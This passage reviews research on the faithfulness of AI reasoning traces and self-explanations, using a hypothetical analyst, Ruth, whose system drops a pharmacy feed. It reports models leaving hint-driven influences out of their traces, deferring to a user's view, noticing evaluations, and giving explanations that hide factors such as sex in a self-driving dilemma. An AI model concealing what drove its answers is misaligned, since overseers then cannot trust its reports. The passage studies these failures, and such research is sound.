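Suppose a trace in Ruth's system reads, "There is an old memo that calls pharmacy data worthless. Let me look at the delivery record." It then discusses the late deliveries and recommends dropping the feed. The trace mentions the memo but doesn't give it as a reason, so whether it counts as faithful depends on whether the test accepts a mention alone.

The choice of rule can greatly change the result. The 54% for the professor's opinion came from a judge that Young asked whether the answer depended on the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares this with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The second method found an acknowledgement in 1,978 of the same 2,034 traces, or 97%. It found one in 883 traces where the judge did not, while the judge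 found one in only two traces where the second method did not.

Across all five kinds of hint, the judge's rate was 70% and the second method's was 83%. The order of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the second method and seventh according to the judge. DeepSeek-R1 has three published figures: 39% from Anthropic's study, and 75% and 95% from Young's two methods. The counting method explains only part of that spread, because Young also worded the hints more explicitly and may have used a later version of the model.

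Model judges make mistakes as well. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their judge's output with their own labels. Only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. A faithfulness rate is therefore most useful for comparing conditions within one study. Gema and colleagues made this kind of comparison by moving the same text from the user's message to a tool result. When they rescored the results with a second judge, the rates were higher but the main pattern was the same.

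### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Other tests leave the prompt alone and change the trace to find out which parts of it affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Each cut, after sentence i, gives an answer and a confidence pᵢ, which is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

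They applied this to three open-weight models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. The rise was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump on a set of mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through the trace in that model, depending on the problem set, and only 13–23% of the way through in gemma-4-26B. After the boundary, the traces often continued with hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed.

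Scalena and colleagues then shifted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics by up to five each. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered half of the numbers instead, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. In the runs with a corrupted ending, the model could still read the intact first part, but in the other runs it had only the damaged first part. The ending also had some effect, since heavy corruption there changed 28% of the answers. The study left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning. It also measured what the model would answer if forced to stop, which may differ from what it would have concluded on its own.

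In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). On questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start of the trace, long before another model could predict it from the written text. On graduate-level science questions, the two predictors improved at more similar rates, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the answer. Boppana and colleagues therefore link superfluous reasoning to easy questions, but Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a later point at which further steps stop helping, roughly 70–85% of the way through the trace on most tasks.

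The later passages of a trace are the most likely to mislead readers. The system may write "let me double-check this" several paragraphs after settling on its answer, which can wrongly suggest that it tested its conclusion. Backtracking can still be informative. Boppana and colleagues found it almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably, although they could not consistently match individual reversals to individual shifts.

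A model's answer can be correct even when its stated reasoning is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school mathematics with reasoning steps that a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning traces, even though all the training examples were valid. According to the paper, such a model may still have reasoned usefully in its internal computation.

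### An influence that the trace carries but does not mention

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a hint can still be part of how the hint affected the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with a trace that a model had written under the influence of a hint without mentioning it. When they attached the trace to the original question without the hint, the hinted answer became more likely.

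The same could have happened with the memo. After reading that pharmacy data were worthless, the system might have looked harder for faults in the feed and found the late deliveries, which might then have swayed its recommendation. The explanation "The feed was late" would be true but would leave out what prompted the search. Zaman and Srivastava call this incompleteness and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. No short text can list everything that influenced a computation involving billions of numbers.

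They also sampled many traces for the same question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model and the professor's opinion, at least one of 16 traces did so close to 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the models can report the hint but often leave it out. But if each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Ruth gets one explanation for each recommendation, so the rate for a single trace matters more to her. In the smaller models, extra samples hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual marks, so some influences may rarely appear in the explanations however often she asks.

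An incomplete explanation can have the same practical effect as an unfaithful one, though "incomplete" sounds milder. Owen spent two days fixing the delays because nobody told him about the memo.

### Whether a model can explain itself at all

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the problem is more fundamental than omissions. When a user asks for an explanation of an output, the system runs the model again and predicts one token after another, just as it did for the output. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on facts about how the output came about, such as the training data, parameters or activations involved. If the model has no access to those facts while it generates the explanation, the explanation can't include them. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no essential difference,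 because the explanation still has no grounding in the mechanism.

Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. In one example, New York lawyers filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. That answer was also just generated output, so there was no more reason to believe it than the first.

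The argument applies most directly to explanations generated after the answer, like the sentence Ruth received. It applies less to a trace generated before the answer, because a trace can affect the answer even if the model has no insight into its own workings. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the early part of a trace, the answer often changed. In those cases the trace was one of the causes of the answer, though it may not explain why the model generated those particular sentences.

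A post-hoc explanation can be true even if the model lacks access to what drove its answer. If the memo is still in the conversation when Ruth asks, the same model processes it again and may correctly name it as the reason. That would be an informed guess about the earlier output, and tests of prediction can measure how accurate such guesses are.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, accept Sarkar's point about access but argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations either. Many of these tests change the input and compare the outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues see three problems with this:

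- The same model can give different answers and different explanations to identical input, so a single run proves little.
- Small changes in form, such as a missing comma, can change an answer. A researcher who edits a prompt may therefore see an effect of the edit itself and mistake it for an effect of the meaning.
- Deleting the words that an explanation names may not remove their influence. A model may still label a review as positive after researchers have removed every positive word, because it fills the gap from what it learned in training.

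The third problem mainly affects tests that delete words, and planted hints largely avoid it. A stray comma is also unlikely to make a model switch to one particular wrong answer in a third of all runs. The first two problems are more serious for judging any single case. Repeating runs and comparing the results with those from neutral edits would reduce both problems.

Planted hints have a different weakness, which is that they are artificial. Staff at the health office will not tell the system which answer a Stanford professor favours. The hints push towards wrong answers on exam questions, and some models detect that something is odd. In one condition that Gema and colleagues tested, 14% of one model's traces showed awareness of being in an evaluation. The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant. A model that acknowledges 90% of planted hints might acknowledge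 a far smaller share of the ordinary influences on its work, or a larger one.

Sarkar (and, separately, Herrewijnen and colleagues) recommend broadly the same use for self-explanations, as arguments for people to examine. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Both points apply to Ruth's case. She can check the delivery log and find that the feed really was late three weeks running. That is useful to know about the feed, but it doesn't show whether the system will favor bringing the feed back once it is on time.

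### What Ruth can infer from a missing reason

Suppose Ruth knows about the memo and thinks there is a 50% chance that it swayed the recommendation. Young's keyword counts give a rough estimate of how much she learns when an explanation doesn't mention it. When models had followed a hint, 12% of traces and 67% of visible answers contained no related words. If the system never mentions a memo that played no part, a full trace that omits the memo lowers the probability that it mattered from 50% to 11% (0.12 / 1.12). If she has only the visible answer and it omits the memo, the probability falls only to 40% (0.67 / 1.67).

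So an omission from the full trace would be fairly good evidence, but she receives only the short explanation, where an omission is weak evidence. Both figures are probably too optimistic for a memo in a folder, because models acknowledge what a tool returns much less often. The calculation also requires her to have thought of the memo. If she hasn't, a fluent paragraph about late deliveries won't prompt her to look for it.

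Reading the stated reasoning more carefully would not help much. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, had a language model judge from the text alone whether reasoning traces were faithful. On traces from one model, the judge averaged 57.5% over five datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that used the model's internal activations reached about 75%, but customers of a closed commercial model can't access those activations.

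Ruth can, however, run a small experiment. She asks for the recommendation 20 times without the memo and 20 times with it. If the system recommends dropping the feed in 8 runs without the memo and 16 with it, the memo accounts for roughly half or more of those 16. She still won't know whether the memo caused Monday's recommendation, but she and Owen will know to take it out of the folder before spending two days on the delays.

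A team would have to repeat the experiment when the provider changes the model. A new version may weigh the memo differently, and its explanations may leave out more or less. In Young's results, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints it followed and the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 90%. A team that had learned how often one version left out an influence on its answers would have been wrong to assume the same rate for the other.

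## Tests of whether explanations help predict what a model will do

Ruth and Owen could plan next month's work without knowing what caused Monday's recommendation, as long as they could predict what the system would recommend next. Tests of counterfactual simulatability measure how well an explanation lets people make such predictions. An observer reads a model's explanation and predicts how the model will answer a changed question, and researchers compare the prediction with the model's actual answer. The tests don't need a planted hint, so they can cover a much wider range of influences.

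### Measuring the gain

An observer can often predict well without any explanation, for instance by assuming that a small change to the question will leave the answer as it was. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured accuracy with and without the explanation, and divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

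If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 with the explanation, the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, meaning that observers made a third fewer errors. A value of 1 means that every prediction was right with the explanation, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative value means that observers did worse with it. The figure becomes unstable when observers are already nearly perfect. A rise from 0.96 to 0.98 counts as a gain of one half, although only two more predictions in a hundred were right.

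### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues used seven public datasets. In six, the model classified a person from a short description, for example by judging whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the first six, the changed question was another real record that differed from the original in one or two features, such as age or education. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers, and five language models, four of them also among the eighteen, made the predictions.

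One record described a married woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree, in a badly paid entry-level sales job that she had held for at most two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently she had joined, and Sonnet 4.5's stressed the low pay and junior post for someone of her age and education. In a changed version of the record, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2's explanation would lead a reader to expect a different answer for this version, while Sonnet 4.5's would lead a reader to expect the same answer. Both models answered as their explanations suggested, and all five predictors correctly predicted both answers. When the researchers swapped the two explanations, all five got both wrong.

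Explanations improved the average prediction for all eighteen models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Normalised gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. The table covers the ten models for which the paper also lists how often all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
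|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 18% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 33% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 27% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |
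| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave the worst explanations, but above a modest size, there was no clear trend between model size and explanation quality. Longer reasoning before the answer also made little difference. The models tested were the leading ones in January 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by sampling each many times. An observer who always named the most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were less than half of these limits.

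For the Qwen models, the researchers also gave some predictors the full reasoning trace instead of the explanation written for the user. The explanations improved predictions more than the traces did, although they averaged 135 words and the traces 722. Ruth, who sees only the short version, may therefore lose little when predicting ordinary cases, but she loses more when looking for an influence that the explanation leaves out.

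The average normalised gain was much higher on the diabetes records (43%) than on the moral dilemmas (6%). For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so predictors would have done better to ignore that model's explanations.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

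| Family of the model being predicted | Normalised gain with its own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was better than an outside model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. The difference is statistically solid but small. An explanation from a model with no access to the one being predicted gave about nine tenths of the gain.

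These explanations therefore probably convey mostly general knowledge about why a capable model would give a certain answer. Such knowledge is useful when the model's reasons are the usual ones. Any competent system could have told Ruth that late data are a reason to drop a feed. But a generic explanation would miss a local cause, such as the old memo in her project folder.

### When all five predictors were wrong

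The last column of the first table gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that every predictor was wrong after reading them. The share ranges from roughly 6% to 15%. The count doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

In one clear case, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. Its explanation gave a general rule that staying on course is preferable to swerving into people, even if they are crossing illegally. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A reader of that rule would expect the barrier again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men and spared the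 women, though the explanation had not given sex as a reason. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

However, hidden social bias did not account for most of the misleading explanations. On the income records, misleading explanations were more common when the changed record differed in education or occupation, and about equally common whether or not it differed in race, sex or age. On the cancer records, they were 1.8 times as likely when radiation therapy changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to a task. Ruth would have little warning, because an explanation can be wrong about the very features she would expect it to cover.

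### Twenty-eight people try the same task

Language models made all the predictions in the tests described so far. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. The participants saw a yes-or-no question that required some general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation and made the prediction again. Each time, they had to choose yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

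When participants saw explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but the phase with explanations always came second, so some of that increase may come from seeing the same question again.

The average hides large differences between kinds of follow-up question:

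| What the follow-up question did | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a condition ("If CT scans were free for everyone, ...") | 36% | 40% |
| Asked something related that a language model had written (three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| Replaced the key term with a related word | 76% | 80% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

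The first row is closest to Ruth's situation, since she wants to know what happens if the delays end. People did worse there than a coin toss would have, with or without the explanation.

The participants also wrote down how they reached each prediction, and Hong and Roth discuss some of these notes. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that was also relevant to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national programme of free and reduced-price school lunches, and a participant used that to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed lunches. When the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase of the original question, people had already guessed that the answer would stay the same, and the explanation only confirmed it.

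Explanations helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they had not discussed. A participant who had read that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align" could not tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer after one of the conditions changed. Some explanations made predictions worse. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would classify police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

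According to these notes, Ruth's explanation would help her predict what happens to another late feed if lateness is the criterion, but not what happens to a feed that has recovered.

### Why the model judges seemed to gain more

Hong and Roth used two language models as judges in the same kind of task. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. Both gains are far above the 2 points for people, but the scoring was different because a judge could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer.

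One condition shows the effect. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4's step-by-step explanations on follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which the judge guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Overall accuracy (the product of the two) | 66.0% | 80.9% |

Most of the judge's 15-point gain came from guessing on more questions. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined, as people in effect had to, the explanation would have raised its overall accuracy by only 7 points, from about 78% to 85%. The explanation still helped, because the judge guessed on more questions without losing accuracy. But comparing its 15-point gain with people's 2-point gain greatly overstates how much better models use explanations than people do.

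### Finding causes by editing prompts

Records with a dozen features are tidy compared with most of what people ask language models to do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searched for its causes. Their automated pipeline has four steps:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users.
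2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigating agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, run the model again after each edit, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 runs.

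Further edits narrowed down the cause. The names `upper` and `lower` produced the error in about 57% of runs, and `range` and `offset` in about 20%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. Adding a comment that explained what each input did lowered the error rate only to 73%. Gemma evidently relied on the range the names suggested rather than on the arithmetic, which it had traced correctly step by step in the same answer.

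Such an investigation costs one or two dollars. It automates the kind of experiment Ruth could run on the memo, and it works even if the model's own explanation is wrong.

### Three tools that read a model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Its score was how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictor scored 0.814 for behaviour by Gemma-3-27B when it read the conversation alone.

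The predictor could then use one of three tools that read Gemma's internal activations. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders turn activations into written descriptions, and sparse autoencoders split them into labelled features. The predictor's scores with these tools were 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812, respectively, so none helped. Two other predictors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better with the tools either, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of them.

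This seems to be because the tools show which ideas are active but rarely how one leads to another. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases in which an edit changed the model's behaviour, and the written descriptions that the predictor had requested stated the causal link in only 3. Vaguer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what was visible in the conversation.

Some clues misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect, because the tool's descriptions were about famous streamers and xqc is one.

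The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies, where researchers trained a secret or a quirk into a model. A planted secret shows up as an idea foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, among many other possible causes. The test covered only tools that read a model's activity without altering it, so methods that intervene inside the model might do better.

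The models' own explanations did no better on this material. Karvonen and colleagues gave five predictors of varying strength explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and none of the predictors improved. They suggest that Mayne and colleagues got a more favourable result because they studied classifications of structured records rather than odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Ruth's system does both kinds of work, so its explanations may be a fair guide to how it treats a routine table of delivery times but a poor guide to a recommendation that surprised her.

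### Training models to predict and explain themselves

Developers could train models to explain themselves well enough to be predictable. Karvonen and colleagues used tens of thousands of their experimental results to train the two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including a different type of conversation, and came close to the score Opus 4.8 got from reading the same conversation. They also improved on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes when asked whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the removal did change its answer and 9% of those where it did not.

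The training did not give the models special insight into their own behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a similarly sized Llama model on each other's results as well as their own, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. This result fits poorly with the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations, though that advantage was small and came from a different task.

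Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The trained explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than with the conversation alone. In the explanations, the models predicted with great confidence that specific edits would change the behaviour, and they were often wrong. A team might well prefer such explanations to vague ones, and that preference would make the errors more damaging.

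Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning trace instead. Their method rewards a trace if another model can use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When a trace fails, the model rewrites it, and training then favours the better version. In tests with planted hints, training raised by 35 points a score for how well the predictor identifies both the answers that a hint changed and those it did not. On one set of logic questions, the predictor identified 87% of the hint-driven answers, up from 12%.

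In one trace produced after training, about a husband's stolen donut, the model first reasons that eating it was wrong, then says it will adjust its response to the user's view that it was no big deal, and gives the user's answer. The model still defers to the user, but readers can now see this in the trace.

On general questions the gain was only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it arose because the models' answers became easier to predict even without the trace. Training on hints did not help with general questions, or vice versa. Training on hints also barely helped with hints against an option, such as a note marking an answer as incorrect. A trace needs only one sentence to mention a hint, but a general question can change in many ways, and the trace has to convey a rule that covers them.

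The experimental results used for training describe the model before training, so they can become out of date if training changes its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried a version that penalised any change in the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. This kept its behaviour nearly the same but did not improve the predictions.

### Why a model's gain is a poor guide to Ruth's

The normalised gain was about 5% for Hong and Roth's participants and 11–37% for the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study. These figures do not directly compare people with machines, because the two studies used different questions and GPT-4 is much older than most of the models in the second. There are still good reasons to expect people and machines to differ.

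An explanation can only correct errors that its reader would otherwise make. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a small change in the record to change the answer in 17–39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations lowered that to 12–20%. Hong and Roth's participants often began with the opposite assumption, that the model would repeat its answer. For readers who assume this, much of the benefit that Mayne and colleagues measured would disappear.

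The gain also depends on how much the reader already knows. The weakest of the five predictors improved by 12 points and the strongest by 5. Ruth has watched her system for months and may already predict its routine recommendations well, so a new colleague could learn more from the same explanation than she would.

Researchers also can't assume that a model judge will respond as a person would. On questions that people had also answered, Hong and Roth's model judge matched the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time. A judge's mistakes only lower a score, but a person's confidence affects what they do next. If the explanation makes Ruth feel sure, she may not check before Owen starts on the delays.

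### How the choice of questions changes the result

The results of these studies also depend on which changed questions the researchers asked. If the change is trivial, everyone predicts correctly with or without the explanation. If it is too large, the test starts to measure what the observer knows about the model beyond the explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. To predict the model's answer on whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model would give the bill, which the explanation does not cover. In their own data, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B shrank as the records became less similar.

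Researchers can also choose harder or easier cases. Hase and Potts kept only general questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the predictor could not succeed by giving its own answer. Karvonen and colleagues started from behaviour that had surprised another model. Mayne and colleagues drew on real records, partly to avoid absurd combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. Their results therefore better reflect ordinary cases, but features in real records often change together, so an explanation can name the wrong feature and still lead to a correct prediction.

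Ruth's case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the memo alone decides whether the system drops the pharmacy feed, and that she predicts from the explanation that the feed was late:

| Changed case | Ruth's prediction | The system's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Feed a week later still, memo in the folder | drop | drop |
| Feed on time, memo gone | keep | keep |
| Feed on time, memo in the folder | keep | **drop** |
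| Feed late, memo gone | drop | **keep** |

The explanation would get a perfect score on a test made up of the first two cases and zero on a test made up of the last two. Owen's two days of work on the delays produced the third case.

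## Experiments on what readers take from an explanation

Ruth read one sentence about a late feed and concluded that the system would bring the feed back once it recovered. Experiments can show where conclusions like hers go wrong, because the researchers choose the text and know the correct reading. In most of these experiments, readers decide whether to accept a model's answer, which is a simpler judgement than Ruth's. One experiment tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones.

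### Finding the sentence that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested which earlier sentences a later sentence in a reasoning trace depended on. They used traces that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and after each deletion the model rewrote the later sentence from the remaining text. The model always chose the most probable token, so chance could not affect the result. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, the original depended on the deleted sentence.

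Levy and colleagues then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that the target depended on. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if that one were missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a technical background did no better than the others, and spending longer on a question did not help.

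In one question, the problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option of the four was a filler sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When it was removed, the model started to consider what to work out first. Another option seems the natural choice because it repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres. But the model wrote much the same target without it, presumably because the facts were still in the problem.

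Deleting sentences from a trace shows which one influences the model's next sentence, but that may not be the one that supports the answer. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing even though the model uses the fact. The models solved all of these problems, so many of the dependencies between sentences may have made no difference to the answer. Even so, people who read a trace as an argument from fact to conclusion were usually wrong about how the model got from one sentence to the next.

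Accuracy depended strongly on the model. Participants were right 38% of the time on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% of the time on traces from Qwen3-32B, worse than guessing. If a provider replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen3-32B, ways of reading traces that had helped a team a little might start to mislead it.

On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. That choice was right on only about 40% of these questions (the paper's abstract gives 42%). So if Ruth and Owen read a trace and agree about it, that is weak evidence that they have understood the model.

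### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Readers may not care which sentence steered the model if the explanation helps them spot bad recommendations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help in this way, using problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation or none.

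The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong,

share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For the group that saw the full trace, this gives 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation for the other groups gives the third column of the table. (Shares that the paper reports directly differ from these by up to 1.4 points.)

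| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Justification of the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't support this well. An explanation that only persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. The trace raised acceptance by 15 points for right answers and by 2 points for wrong ones. People who saw the trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw both sides. The one-sided justification fits the conclusion better, but it also raised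 acceptance more for right answers (14 points) than for wrong ones (5 points).

The sample is also too small for firm conclusions. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups in either column has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The lower acceptance of wrong answers in the group that saw both sides could easily be due to chance. Only the largest increases for right answers reach that margin.

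Arguments on both sides are still attractive because they give the reader something to weigh. For the pharmacy feed, the system might add that the delays could be temporary and that the remaining feeds cover fewer districts. But the value of these arguments depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that it is right nine times in ten and that people keep accepting answers at the rates in the table. With arguments on both sides, 66% of their judgements would be correct, compared with 73% with the trace and 90% if they accepted every answer. People would probably accept more answers from a better system, but a format that makes them more sceptical can do more harm than good when errors are rare and have minor consequences.

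### Sources, contradictions and a confident tone

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. Its 308 participants each received eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictitious assistant answered half of the questions wrongly. Its response could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

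| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. Accuracy was low because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. The comparison between rows is more informative. The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5 points, much like the one-sided justification in the entrance-exam study. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. People given both the explanation and sources accepted more wrong answers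 than people given sources alone.

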